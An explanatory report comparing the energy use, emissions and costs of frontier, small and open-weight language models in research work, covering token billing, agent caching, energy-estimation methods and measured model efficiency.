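# Energy and money costs of frontier AI models compared with smaller and open models in research work

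## What a researcher chooses between, and what drives the cost

Large language models are programs that produce text by predicting it one piece at a time. Researchers in most disciplines now use them to read papers, draft manuscripts, write code, label data and run analyses. The choice of model affects the quality of the work, its cost, and its electricity use and emissions. Frontier models are the most capable general models available at a given time. They are usually large and closed, and their developers sell access to them. Small models need so little computation that they run on one graphics card (the kind of chip that does most AI computing) or sell for a small fraction of frontier prices. Open-weight models are those whose parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, anyone can download and run. One proposed rule is to use the least powerful model that is adequate to the task,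 meaning that its errors on that task are too few and too harmless to change the research result.

### What researchers use the models for

In July 2026 OpenAI began giving academics free use of its best models, a programme it announced in *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 of the participants. Reading and writing account for over half of the average scientist's messages, with 28% for reading and learning and 27% for writing and communication, according to *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a summary of the study by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. About two thirds of the scientists also used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. After roughly a third of requests, they followed up to ask for a clarification, a check or a revision. In the accompanying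 survey, 45.4% named the time spent checking and correcting output as a difficulty, making it the most common one.

All three authors have ties to OpenAI. Liao is a paid contractor there and a researcher at Berkeley, Shan is an employee, and Chatterji holds positions at both Duke University and OpenAI. These ties probably matter less for the message counts than for the survey, in which participants estimated that their work would have taken about 1.9 times as long without AI. The counts are limited in other ways. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) reports that software sorted the messages and no person read them, which protects privacy but rules out a check by hand, and that all the participants were already interested in AI.

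The participants also paid nothing, so their habits are poor evidence of what researchers would choose when spending their own grant money. OpenAI did find that most of them could have managed on less. The pilot gave out ChatGPT Pro, the expensive subscription, yet most participants' use would have fitted within the limits of the cheaper Plus, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* (2026). (This is a finding about the volume of use. It doesn't show that a weaker model would have given good enough answers.)

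Other AI companies have published similar studies. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues at Google (2026) combined data on 15 million interactions with Gemini models and a survey of over 600 scientists. They found that scientists use language models for general analysis, coding and preparing manuscripts, and specialised models, such as the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold, for predictions within a discipline. The surveyed scientists use specialised models about as much as coding assistants. The choice between frontier, small and open-weight language models therefore affects only part of a laboratory's AI spending, though it may affect nearly all of a historian's or sociologist's.

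### Tokens, inference and the bill

A language model handles text as *tokens*, fragments that average about three quarters of an English word, so a 3,000-word article comes to about 4,000 tokens. Providers bill by the token, and the number of tokens also largely determines how much computation, and so how much electricity, a request takes.

Training is the process that sets a model's parameters, and *inference* is running the trained model to produce output. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research institute Epoch AI, puts recent frontier training at around 10²⁶ calculations and a single chatbot reply at around 10¹⁴. By those figures one training run takes as much calculation as a trillion replies. A researcher who sends a prompt directly causes only the inference, and whether to add a share of the training is an accounting decision that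 can change an estimate a good deal. Ostrovsky's own figure, about 0.6 watt-hours for a 100-word message to a free chatbot, does include a share of the cost of developing the model. (A watt-hour, or Wh, keeps a 10-watt bulb lit for six minutes; 1,000 Wh make a kilowatt-hour.)

People who use a model through a chat window usually pay a subscription, or nothing. Programs reach the model through an application programming interface (API), and there the developer publishes a *list price* per million tokens. It has several parts:

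- *Fresh input* is text that the model processes for the first time: the question, the instructions, an attached paper.
- *Cache writes* store processed input for later use. Some providers charge for this separately.
- *Cache reads* are input that the model has already processed and re-reads from memory.
- *Output* is what the model writes.

Output costs the most per token because the model generates it one token at a time (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*). Fresh input costs less, and cache reads cost by far the least because the provider reuses work it has already done.

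Many models also have a *reasoning mode*, in which they write long intermediate reasoning before answering. Providers bill this reasoning as output even where the user sees only a summary, so a one-line answer can include charges for a thousand expensive tokens. A comparison of two models that ignores this setting may be badly off.

### Why agents use so many tokens

An *agent* is a model that runs in a loop. It calls a tool (such as a search engine, a file reader or a program that runs code), reads the result and continues until the task is done. The model keeps no memory between rounds, so the software around it resends the whole history each time.

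Take an agent that starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and files and adds 2,000 tokens in each round, of which the model writes 500 and a tool returns 1,500. It reads 10,000 tokens in round 1, 12,000 in round 2 and 108,000 in round 50. With $S$ tokens at the start, $d$ added per round and $N$ rounds, the total is

$$N S + d\,\frac{N(N-1)}{2}$$

which comes to 2.95 million tokens for this run. Only 108,000 of them are new material. The other 96% are re-reading. A run of 100 rounds would read 10.9 million tokens, nearly four times as many for twice the rounds. (Bai and colleagues call this growth exponential, but with a steady addition per round it is quadratic.)

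Suppose that a cache read costs a tenth as much as fresh input and output costs five times as much as fresh input, leaving aside any charge for cache writes. The 50-round run then costs the equivalent of 108,000 fresh input tokens for new material, 125,000 for output and 284,000 for re-reading. Re-reading makes up over half of the bill, even though cache reads are the cheapest kind of token. Without a cache, the run would cost about six times as much.

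Bai and colleagues ran eight models on 500 real software problems and found that an agent's task took, on average, about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model they analyzed in detail, cache reads were the largest item at every stage, in both tokens and dollars. These are coding tasks, run on models that are now a generation or more old, so the exact ratio won't carry over to an agent that searches archives, but the mechanism of repeatedly rereading earlier context should.

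Reading and writing account for the most ChatGPT messages, but they may not use the most tokens. If one conversation in a hundred were an agent run of the size that Bai and colleagues measured, and the rest were ordinary chats, that run would use over nine tenths of the tokens. Long jobs are not that rare among scientists. OpenAI estimates that nearly 7% of the scientific requests from the heaviest users in each field, and 3.5% of those from other researchers, were for work that would take a person four hours or more. Not all of those requests will have started an agent, but a laboratory that wants to know where its money goes should look at long jobs first.

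### Large or small, closed or open-weight, rented or owned

People discussing AI models often confuse three separate facts: how large a model is, whether anyone may download it, and whose machine runs it.

When comparing costs, a model's size means how much computation it needs per token. Developers of closed models seldom publish the number of parameters, so buyers have to judge size by price and speed. Closed models can also be small. OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 family, which the academics received in July, has three models: Sol for the hardest problems, Terra for everyday research and Luna for quick, light tasks. A researcher can move from Sol to Luna without changing provider.

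Open models vary widely in size. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs a rack of specialised hardware. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, released in August 2025, runs on a consumer graphics card, and the larger gpt-oss-120b fits on a single data-centre card. "Open" also has a stricter sense. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves the term *open source* for models released with their training data and code, such as OLMo from the research institute Ai2, so that others can replicate and study them. Few well-known models qualify. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none provides the training data information required by the standard definition of open source.

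A researcher can only rent a closed model, either from its developer or from a cloud company that resells it. The developer of an open-weight model may also sell access to it, and hosting companies such as Fireworks rent out many open-weight models by the token. A laboratory can also run an open-weight model itself on a laptop, a workstation or a university cluster. Readers of a methods section that reports only "an open model" therefore can't tell where the data went or whose electricity was used. If the laboratory owns the machine, the hardware costs the same whether it is busy or idle, so the cost of each task depends heavily on *utilisation*, the share of the machine's capacity that the laboratory uses.

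| | Closed (rented only) | Open-weight (rented or self-hosted) |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Amazon Ergo |
| Small | GPT-5.6 Luna | gpt-oss-20b |

### How far open-weight models trail

Most estimates for 2026 put the best open-weight models three to six months behind the best closed ones, though there is a case for a larger number. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag on the Progress Index, a scale that the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached its score. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, had 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model,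 had 323 and was 177 days behind. This is the lag behind what a researcher can buy, since developers may have stronger models that they have not released. On its own index, Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026, about the gap in capability between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimates that open models lag frontier models by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions are not published. Developers can train towards public questions, deliberately or not, so the private figure is probably the better guide to how a model will do on an unfamiliar research task.

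For a lot of research work, a lag of either size may make no difference, because last year's models could already do the task. Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, argues that open and closed models can both do tasks that would take a person under eight hours, and that closed models do better only on longer ones. Its argument uses data from METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI can complete. Mozilla's headline figure of about 12 hours for the closed model Claude Opus 4.6 is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and someone who plans to publish the result will want a higher success rate.

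### A worked example: screening 20,000 abstracts

The cost calculations all use one simple example. A team preparing a literature review gets 20,000 results from its database searches and has to decide from each abstract whether to read the full paper. For each result, a program sends a model the review's inclusion criteria and the abstract (about 600 tokens together), and the model returns a decision with a short reason (about 50 tokens). The whole job takes 20,000 × 600 = 12 million input tokens and 20,000 × 50 = 1 million output tokens.

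Each abstract is a separate request, so no history builds up, and the team can screen a sample by hand to measure the model's error rate. Using reasoning mode, with 1,000 reasoning tokens per abstract, would raise output from 1 million tokens to 21 million. The 50-round agent described above reads 2.95 million tokens on a single task, so four such runs read about as much as the entire screening job, although most of the agent's input is billed at the cache-read rate.

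## Estimating the energy and emissions of a piece of research work

Researchers outside the large AI companies can't meter the electricity that a prompt uses, but they can estimate it by multiplying the number of tokens by a published figure for energy per token. They can then convert the electricity to emissions. The result will often be too high or too low by a factor of two or more. That is accurate enough to show whether a job's energy use and emissions are significant, but rarely enough to rank two similar frontier models.

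### The procedure

1. Take the token counts from the logs, separately for fresh input, cache writes, cache reads and output.
2. Multiply each count by an energy factor, in watt-hours per 1,000 tokens.
3. Add the data centre's overhead (the rest of the server, idle machines, cooling) if the factor omits it.
4. Multiply the electricity by the carbon intensity of the grid, in grams of CO₂e per kWh. (CO₂e, or carbon dioxide equivalent, also counts other greenhouse gases, weighted by their warming effect.)
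5. Repeat with low and high values for whatever is most uncertain, and report the range.

Bistline and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, a white paper from the carbon-accounting company Watershed, give a formula for steps 2 to 4. With a separate term for cache reads, it is

$$E = P\,\bigl[\,e_{\text{in}}\,(F + cR) + e_{\text{out}}\,O\,\bigr], \qquad M = \frac{E\,g}{1000}$$

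$F$ is fresh input plus cache writes, $R$ is cache reads and $O$ is output, all in thousands of tokens. The energy factors $e_{\text{in}}$ and $e_{\text{out}}$ are in Wh per 1,000 tokens. The fraction $c$ is the energy used to re-read a cached token divided by the energy used to process a fresh one. $P$ is the overhead multiplier, which is 1 if the energy factors already include overhead. $E$ is the electricity in Wh, $g$ is the grid's carbon intensity in grams per kWh, and $M$ is the emissions in grams.

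For a model that a large cloud company serves, the white paper proposes 0.32 Wh per 1,000 input tokens and 0.96 Wh per 1,000 output tokens, and it puts the average US grid at 341 g per kWh. The abstract-screening job has 12 million input tokens, 1 million output tokens and no cache reads, so it uses

$$0.32 \times 12{,}000 + 0.96 \times 1{,}000 = 4{,}800 \text{ Wh}$$

The screening job uses 4.8 kWh and emits 1.6 kg of CO₂e. An average American household uses about 29 kWh a day, according to Ostrovsky, so the job takes about a sixth of a household's daily electricity. Reasoning mode would raise the totals to 24 kWh and 8.2 kg if it added 1,000 output tokens per abstract. The 50-round agent run from the previous section uses about 150 Wh if reading a cached token takes a tenth of the energy of processing a fresh one. Four such runs read as many tokens as the screening job but use an eighth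 of its electricity.

Anyone who works through an API can get the counts easily, because the provider returns them with each response. Chat subscriptions are harder, since many of them show messages or credits and no tokens. Llopis-Garcia (2026), in *Accounting for Purchased Artificial Intelligence Inference in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Inventories*, offers typical values from large usage logs: 928 input and 282 output tokens for a short chat exchange, and 3,293 and 383 for an exchange about a document. (The input includes the resent conversation and the software's own instructions.)

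If only the bill is available, an economic database can convert dollars into emissions, but the estimate is poor. The white paper's example company spends $100,000 a year on a frontier model. The spending method gives 13.4 tonnes of CO₂e, while token counts give 3.7 to 5.4 tonnes, including a share of training emissions. Llopis-Garcia found that spending methods gave emissions 1.7 to 12.3 times the physical estimate.

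Energy estimates can omit overhead or count it twice. Google has published the only breakdown by a frontier developer. It puts a median prompt at 0.24 Wh, of which the AI chips use 0.14 Wh, the rest of the server 0.06, idle machines on standby 0.02, and cooling and power distribution 0.02. A laboratory that measures only the power draw of its graphics card should therefore multiply by about 1.7 to include overhead. Llopis-Garcia uses 2.0, on the view that most facilities are less efficient than Google's. The white paper counts facility overhead twice, as Llopis-Garcia points out, because it derives its factors from Google's 0.24 Wh, which already includes that overhead, and then multiplies by 1.10 for the facility. The calculations above leave out the 1.10 multiplier.

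### What per-prompt figures measure

Most published figures for AI energy use are per prompt. Google's 2025 figure of 0.24 Wh is for the median text prompt in its Gemini apps. *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (Couch, 2026) quotes the method. Google calculated the average energy per prompt for each model, ranked the models by that average, and reported the average for the model that served the middle prompt in that order. The figure is therefore one model's average, not the measured energy of a single median prompt. It leaves out training, and Google didn't say how many tokens the prompt contained.

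Epoch AI's 0.6 Wh for a short message to a free chatbot, from July 2026, does include a share of the model's development, so the two figures may not conflict at all. Llopis-Garcia collected three estimates of the energy of all model development relative to the energy of serving, which range from 0.67 to 2.5, and settled on 1.5. Adding 1.5 times 0.24 Wh to Google's figure gives 0.6 Wh. (The match may be a coincidence, since Epoch's figure covers free chatbots in general and is a year newer.)

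For research work, the length of the prompt matters far more than this difference. Couch uses three older Epoch estimates for GPT-4o, each for an answer of about 530 tokens. A short question takes about 0.3 Wh, a question with 10,000 tokens of input takes 2.5 Wh, and one with 100,000 tokens of input, roughly a book, takes 40 Wh. Adding a whole book to a brief question could therefore increase its electricity use more than a hundredfold, even though it is still one prompt.

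With agents, the number of prompts tells a reader even less, because a single instruction can start dozens of model calls.

### An eight-week log of agent use

The most complete public record of one person's use is *The real energy use of agentic AI* (The Climate Brink, 2026), in which the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather reports his use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from 31 May to 25 July 2026. Over those eight weeks he typed 1,138 prompts, which triggered more than 14,000 model calls, about 12 per prompt. The calls processed 3.2 billion tokens, of which about 96% were cache reads and only about 0.4% were output.

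Hausfather's best estimate is 170 kWh for 1,138 prompts, with a range of 70 to 330 kWh. That is about 150 Wh per prompt, roughly 600 times Google's median. Multiplying the number of prompts by the usual per-prompt figure for chat would have given about 0.3 kWh.

The token counts are exact, so nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the energy factors, above all $c$. Anthropic charges a tenth of the fresh-input price for a cache read. Hausfather also uses 10% as the central value for energy, with bounds of 1% and 25%. The table redoes the calculation with the rounded token shares and the white paper's factors.

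| Electricity (kWh) | Tokens | Cache read = 1% of fresh input | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache reads | 3,072 million | 10 | 98 | 246 |
| Fresh input and cache writes | 115 million | 37 | 37 | 37 |
| Output | 13 million | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 3,200 million | 59 | 147 | 295 |
| Total × 1.10 for overhead | | 65 | 162 | 324 |

The last row is close to Hausfather's 70, 170 and 330, so the published totals probably include the overhead that the white paper counts twice. That error adds 10%, whereas raising $c$ from 1% to 25% multiplies the total by five. Without a discount for cached tokens, the estimate for the log would exceed 1,000 kWh.

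Llopis-Garcia estimates $c$, the energy of a cache read relative to fresh input, at 17%, but says no published measurement exists. Prices suggest a lower value, while physical reasoning suggests a higher one, because the model still has to read the stored context from memory for every token it writes. Hausfather's 10% is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

Two counting errors could together have raised the estimate to around 750 kWh. Claude Code logs each response as several lines, one per block of content, and every line repeats the token counts for the whole response. Adding up the lines overstates the tokens by a factor of about 2.2, so Hausfather counted each message once, by its identifier. All the files were also stored twice, and the analysis code, which Claude wrote, counted both copies. Hausfather caught this only because the totals looked too high.

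Couch removed the same repeated entries from a different set of Claude Code logs. To check the token count in a way anyone can repeat, Couch priced the tokens at Anthropic's list prices and compared the total with that of a separate cost-tracking tool. The totals agreed to within a dollar on a month's use of about $481.

If the eight weeks are typical, a year would take about 1,100 kWh, a tenth of an average American household's use. On the average US grid, that produces about 370 kg of CO₂e, with a range of 150 to 730 kg. Hausfather compares this to half of a round-trip economy flight between San Francisco and New York, and to about 2% of an average American's yearly emissions. It adds to a person's footprint, but much less than flying or driving can.

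Couch's own estimate for a median session is 41 Wh, compared with Hausfather's 600 Wh, but Couch's session was much smaller. It had 24 requests and 592,000 tokens, while Hausfather's had over a hundred calls and around ten million tokens. Per million tokens, the estimates are closer, at 69 Wh for Couch and 53 Wh for Hausfather. The blog post *AI and Energy*, by a third user of Claude Code, estimates about 100 kWh for nearly two billion tokens in a month, or roughly 50 Wh per million.

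A researcher who runs agents with a working cache can therefore use 50 to 70 Wh per million tokens as a rule of thumb. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Couch and Hausfather both assume that a cache read takes a tenth of the energy of fresh input. The logs contain so many cache reads that this assumption largely determines the result.

At Llopis-Garcia's typical token counts, 20 exchanges about documents every working day, without agents or reasoning mode, would use about 4 to 6 kWh in a year, which is as much as Hausfather's agents used in two days.

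### How far the energy factors disagree

Bistline and colleagues had to guess the length of Google's median prompt to get a figure per token. They assumed about 500 tokens in total, and that an output token takes three times the energy of an input token. If the median exchange had the 928 input and 282 output tokens that Llopis-Garcia takes as typical, their per-token factors would fall by more than half.

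Llopis-Garcia estimates energy use from measurements of open-weight models on Nvidia's H100 chips. For each model, the method takes the most efficient setting that delivers at least 20 tokens per second to each user, then adds overhead. It assigns closed models the average for open-weight models in their size class. This gives a best-case estimate, which Llopis-Garcia says is probably too low. Averaging over all the settings that are fast enough, instead of taking the best one, would raise the energy for a frontier model 2.4 times.

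Couch starts from Epoch's figure of 40 Wh for a very long prompt and uses Anthropic's prices to divide it between input and output, an assumption Couch calls "pretty silly" in a footnote. *AgentDecarbonizer* (Yan, Li and Liu, 2026), a study of how to cut agents' emissions, does the same with OpenAI's prices and an outside estimate of 33.8 Wh for a long GPT-5 prompt in reasoning mode.

Applying each set of factors to the same two jobs shows how much the estimate depends on which set is used. The factors below are in Wh per 1,000 tokens and include overhead. The white paper gives no factor for cache reads, so its two rows use 10% of its fresh-input factor.

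| Source of the factors | Fresh input | Cache read | Output | Abstract screening (kWh) | Hausfather's log (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llopis-Garcia, frontier class | 0.20 | 0.033 | 0.66 | 3.0 | 130 |
| Bistline and colleagues, large cloud company | 0.32 | 0.032 | 0.96 | 4.8 | 150 |
| Couch, long prompts | 0.39 | 0.039 | 1.95 | 6.6 | 190–200 |
| Bistline and colleagues, unknown provider | 1.09 | 0.11 | 3.28 | 16 | 500 |
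| Yan and colleagues | 1.78 | 0.18 | 10.67 | 32 | 890 |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of seven for the log and eleven for the screening. For a model from a large developer, the first three rows are probably the better guide. Outside estimates have tended to be too high where anyone could check them. One put a medium-length Gemini prompt at 1.6 to 2.2 Wh, when Google's own median was 0.24. Laboratory benchmarks have a similar bias, because they often send a chip one request at a time, while a commercial service processes many together and splits the energy among them. Bistline and colleagues cite work finding that such benchmarks overstate the energy of real services 4 to 20 times. Bistline's short companion piece, *An open framework for AI emissions measurement*, shows the effect on a hypothetical company, whose yearly emissions come to 54 tonnes on a common benchmark and 3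 to 4 tonnes with the most detailed data. Watershed wants AI companies to publish more and tells them that disclosure will make them look better, so it has some reason to stress this finding, but the reason for the bias is well understood.

The check covers only Google, which designs its own chips and runs unusually efficient data centres. A small company that hosts an open-weight model with little traffic could easily belong in the fourth row.

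Energy per token varies even for a single model on a single machine. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) explains that it depends on prompt and answer length, how many requests share the chip, cache reuse and numerical precision. Even the relative energy use of input and output tokens is unsettled. In the simplified form of the paper's formula, which covers only the graphics card and assumes one request at a time, an input token takes 1.2 to 4 times as much energy as an output token, but every row of the table has input well below output.

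Fixed factors also tend to underestimate the energy used in long sessions, because each output token takes more energy as the context grows. For the screening job, which uses short prompts, a reasonable estimate is "about 5 kWh, probably between 2 and 16". For an agent job, it makes sense to vary $c$ as well as the factors.

### Where the electricity comes from

Carbon intensity can change the emissions of a job as much as the choice of energy factor does. The white paper uses 341 g per kWh for the United States as a whole and 282 g for the region that includes Virginia, where many data centres are. Yan and colleagues list 2025 averages of 208 g for California, 174 g for Great Britain, 164 g for Austria and 68 g for Finland. The screening job would emit 1.6 kg on the average US grid and about 0.3 kg in Finland. (Sources differ on whether to include emissions from extracting and transporting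 fuel. Llopis-Garcia includes them, which adds about 12% to the US figures.)

Users usually don't know which grid powered their requests. Anthropic doesn't disclose where its data centres are, so Hausfather used the US average. Researchers who rent a model through a cloud company can often choose the region, which is one of the few easy ways to lower emissions from the same work. Yan and colleagues simulated moving agent tasks between four grids and delaying them until the power was cleaner. With a 24-hour deadline, this cut estimated emissions by up to 57.9% compared with the average across the grids. Switching region partway through a task can raise emissions, though, because the new data centre has to process the whole context again. Caching alone had cut the emissions of their tasks by about 81%.

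Emissions estimates also depend on whether they credit a company for clean power it buys elsewhere. A *location-based* figure uses the average power mix of the local grid. A *market-based* figure counts the company's contracts for renewable electricity. Meta reports 11,390 tonnes of CO₂e for training its Llama 3.3 model on the location basis and zero on the market basis. Bistline and colleagues recommend reporting both. If a paper reports only one, the location-based figure is easier to compare across providers because it doesn't depend on how each company accounts for its contracts.

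Grid averages also leave out power plants that data centres build for themselves. About 30% of planned US data-centre capacity is due to include on-site generation, and nearly three quarters of that will burn natural gas, according to the white paper. At the 640 g per kWh that Llopis-Garcia uses for on-site gas, the screening job would emit 3.1 kg, nearly double the US-average figure.

### Training, hardware, water and air

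Hausfather's and Couch's estimates cover only the electricity that serving the model takes. Adding the rest is possible, with less confidence at each step.

Training a model uses a fixed amount of energy, so the training energy per token depends on how many tokens the model serves before its developer retires it. No frontier developer publishes that number. Bistline and colleagues assume that training emits 10,000 tonnes of CO₂e, a figure they take from Meta's disclosure, and spread this over 100 trillion tokens to get 0.1 kg per million tokens. Llopis-Garcia starts from OpenAI's statement that GPT-5-Codex served over 40 trillion tokens in its first three weeks, projects this to 695 trillion in a year, and gets about 0.013 kg per million tokens for a frontier model, an eighth of Bistline's estimate.

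The gap is much wider for agents. The electricity in Hausfather's log corresponds to about 58 kg of CO₂e over the eight weeks. At 0.1 kg per million tokens, training would add 320 kg, over five times as much. At 0.013 kg, it would add 41 kg. Bistline and colleagues don't specify whether the 100 trillion tokens include cache reads. If the total excludes them, training emissions should be allocated only to the log's 128 million other tokens, which adds 13 kg at the higher rate. Allocating emissions per token treats a cache read the same as a newly written token, which makes little sense for a log that consists almost entirely of cache reads. Bistline and colleagues recommend reporting training separately, which seems right when the estimates vary this much.

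Epoch AI's reconstructions suggest that final training runs used only about 10% to 23% of research and development computing at three companies. Llopis-Garcia estimates that counting all development would multiply the emissions per token by 1.3 to 3. Ostrovsky reports that the final training of xAI's Grok 4 alone used as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year.

**Hardware.** Making the chips and servers accounts for 4% to 11% of total emissions in the white paper's example. Llopis-Garcia estimates about 4% for manufacturing and data-centre construction together, for a mid-sized model on the world-average grid. This share rises as the electricity gets cleaner. With the same factors, it reaches about a third in Sweden, where the grid emits only 38 g per kWh, so moving work to a clean grid cuts total emissions by less than the grid figures suggest.

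**Water.** Data centres use water for cooling, but power stations use more to generate the electricity, accounting for 69% to nearly 100% of the total in Llopis-Garcia's regional estimates. At the worldwide averages, the screening job on a frontier model would consume roughly 11 litres. Hausfather's eight weeks of heavy agent use would consume about 470 litres, less than a third of the 1,600 litres that Couch quotes as an average American's daily water use. These estimates are less certain than the electricity figures because they depend heavily on how much evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs an analyst attributes to the electricity. A litre also matters more in a dry region than in a wet one. Google used 10.9 billion gallons (about 41 billion litres) in 2025, according to Willison (2026), but company totals like this cover all operations and don't help much in estimating a single job.

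CO₂e figures leave out local air pollution, and no published factor converts tokens into it. xAI installed gas turbines to power its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, where it trained Grok 4. University of Tennessee researchers, in an analysis for TIME, found that levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory disease, spiked in nearby neighbourhoods afterwards. Two models with the same CO₂e per token may do very different amounts of harm to people living near their power sources, so a researcher who cares about this has to look at where the developer gets its power.

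These estimates also leave out the user's own computer. Hausfather omits a 50-watt laptop as negligible. Over an eight-hour day it would use 0.4 kWh, which is an eighth of what the agents used and far more than a day of ordinary chat uses. Most researchers would have the laptop on anyway.

### What the developers disclose

As of October 2026, no major provider published inference energy per token, according to Llopis-Garcia. What they do publish doesn't fit together:

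- Google gives energy and emissions for a median Gemini prompt, with no token count and nothing on training.
- Mistral, the French developer, gives 1.14 g of CO₂e for a 400-token response from its chatbot, without saying how long the input was.
- Meta gives the computing time and emissions of training for its Llama models, and no figure for using them.
- OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query in a 2025 blog post, with no method.
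- Anthropic has published no figure per prompt or per token, as The Climate Brink notes.

The cloud companies that resell these models aren't much more helpful. Amazon's emissions console, launched in April 2026, reports emissions by service and region but gives no per-token figure for AI. Microsoft's dashboard doesn't separate out the OpenAI models it hosts. In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document energy consumption, but the documents go to regulators. Llopis-Garcia also reads the requirement as mainly about training.

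Researchers can't close this gap, but they can report the model's exact name, the dates of use, the region if known, and the number of tokens of each type. Anyone can then redo the estimate in a few minutes once a developer publishes better factors, which would be hard if the paper gave only kilograms of CO₂e.

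## How much energy smaller models save

A smaller model usually uses less energy than a larger one, but the length of its answers and the load on the machine often matter more than its size. Researchers can measure energy use directly only for open-weight models, because they can run those on their own hardware and read the power sensors. Open-weight models with similar scores on standard tests often differ in energy use by a factor of three or more.

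### Scores against measured energy

Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, ran 86 open-weight models with 0.8 billion to 400 billion parameters. They gave each model seven standard tests, covering instruction following, general knowledge, graduate-level science, two levels of mathematics, programming and tool use. Many of the models can run with or without reasoning mode, and Yang and Armour count each mode as a separate configuration, for a total of 134.

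They ran the small models on a desktop card (Nvidia's RTX 5090), the mid-sized ones on a workstation card (the RTX PRO 6000) and the largest on a server with eight H100 cards. They sent each machine more requests than it could process at once, to keep it at full load, and read the cards' power sensors throughout. A configuration's score is its average over the seven tests. Its energy figure is the geometric mean over the same tests, which keeps the long programming test from dominating the result.

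Yang and Armour compare models on score and energy together by looking for the *Pareto frontier*, the set of configurations that no other configuration matches or beats on score while using less energy. (The term is unrelated to frontier models.) Suppose model A scores 75 and uses 50 Wh, while model B scores 74 and uses 200 Wh. B is off the Pareto frontier because A scores higher and uses less energy. Model C, which scores 80 and uses 300 Wh, is on it as long as no configuration scores at least 80 with less energy.

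Of the 82 configurations in the main comparison, 21 are on a Pareto frontier. The other 61 use a median of 2.6 to 4.8 times as much energy, depending on the hardware, as an alternative that scores at least as well. The largest difference was 27-fold, between IBM's Granite-4.2-30b in reasoning mode, which scored 77.6 and used 1,307 Wh for a typical test, and Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B without reasoning, which scored 79.5 and used 49 Wh.

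On all three machines, the top-scoring configuration used reasoning mode, and one without it scored within five points while using 75% to 83% less energy. Replacing a badly chosen model with the one that uses the least energy among those that score as well on these tests would typically save 60% to 80%. When a developer released a successor of the same size, the successor without reasoning mode scored 7.6 points higher for about the same energy.

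The result is fairly robust to chance. When Yang and Armour resampled the scores and energy readings 2,000 times, 18 of the 21 configurations stayed on the Pareto frontier in at least 85% of the resamples. They also ran the mid-sized models on three other machines. Total energy ranged from about half to 2.2 times that of the workstation card, but the order of the models barely changed.

The main limitation for a researcher is that the tests use only questions whose answers a program can check, and none resembles screening abstracts or coding interview transcripts. A five-point difference in average score could mean no difference on a particular research task, or a large one. The energy readings also cover only the graphics cards. Going by Google's breakdown, the whole data centre would use perhaps 1.7 times as much. The study left out models above 400 billion parameters, such as Kimi K3,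 because they exceeded its computing budget.

### Why size and token counts are poor guides

A model's number of parameters is a common but poor stand-in for its energy use, partly because many recent models are *mixtures of experts*, which divide their parameters into groups and use only a few groups for each token. Gemma-4-26B-A4B, for example, has 26 billion parameters but uses about 4 billion at a time. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that, among Alibaba's Qwen 3 models, an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters used 3.6 times as much energy per token as a mixture with 30 billion. Total size still matters because the whole model has to fit in memory. A Qwen 3 mixture with 235 billion parameters needed several cards and used more energy than the 32-billion model, even though only 22 billion of its parameters are active at a time.

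Even among ordinary models, energy rises much more slowly than size. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TokenPowerBench*, found that the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 used 7.3 times as much energy per token as the 1-billion version. (They call this growth super-linear, but it is far below proportional.)

The number of active parameters doesn't reliably predict a model's energy use. In Yang and Armour's data, the rank correlation between the two is 0.28 to 0.52, where 1 would be a perfect match. The number of tokens a model writes is a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.70 to 0.79, but ranking models by it still puts 18% to 24% of pairs in the wrong order. Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-4-E2B wrote almost the same number of tokens, yet their energy use differed 23-fold.

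Token counts alone don't reliably measure energy use, because energy is the number of tokens multiplied by the energy per token, and the two vary almost independently. In very long outputs from four models, Yang and Armour found that each token near the end took 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as one in the first 8,000. A longer answer occupies more of the GPU's memory, so the GPU can work on fewer answers at once and uses more energy per token.

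The token-based estimates in the previous section therefore can't show which of two models is more efficient. Choosing efficient models by token count would find only 10 of the 25 that Yang and Armour identified from energy readings.

### What reasoning mode costs

Yang and Armour tested 44 pairs that differed only in whether reasoning mode was on. Turning it on multiplied energy use by about 3.7 on average and raised the score by a median of 4.5 points. The score fell in eight pairs.

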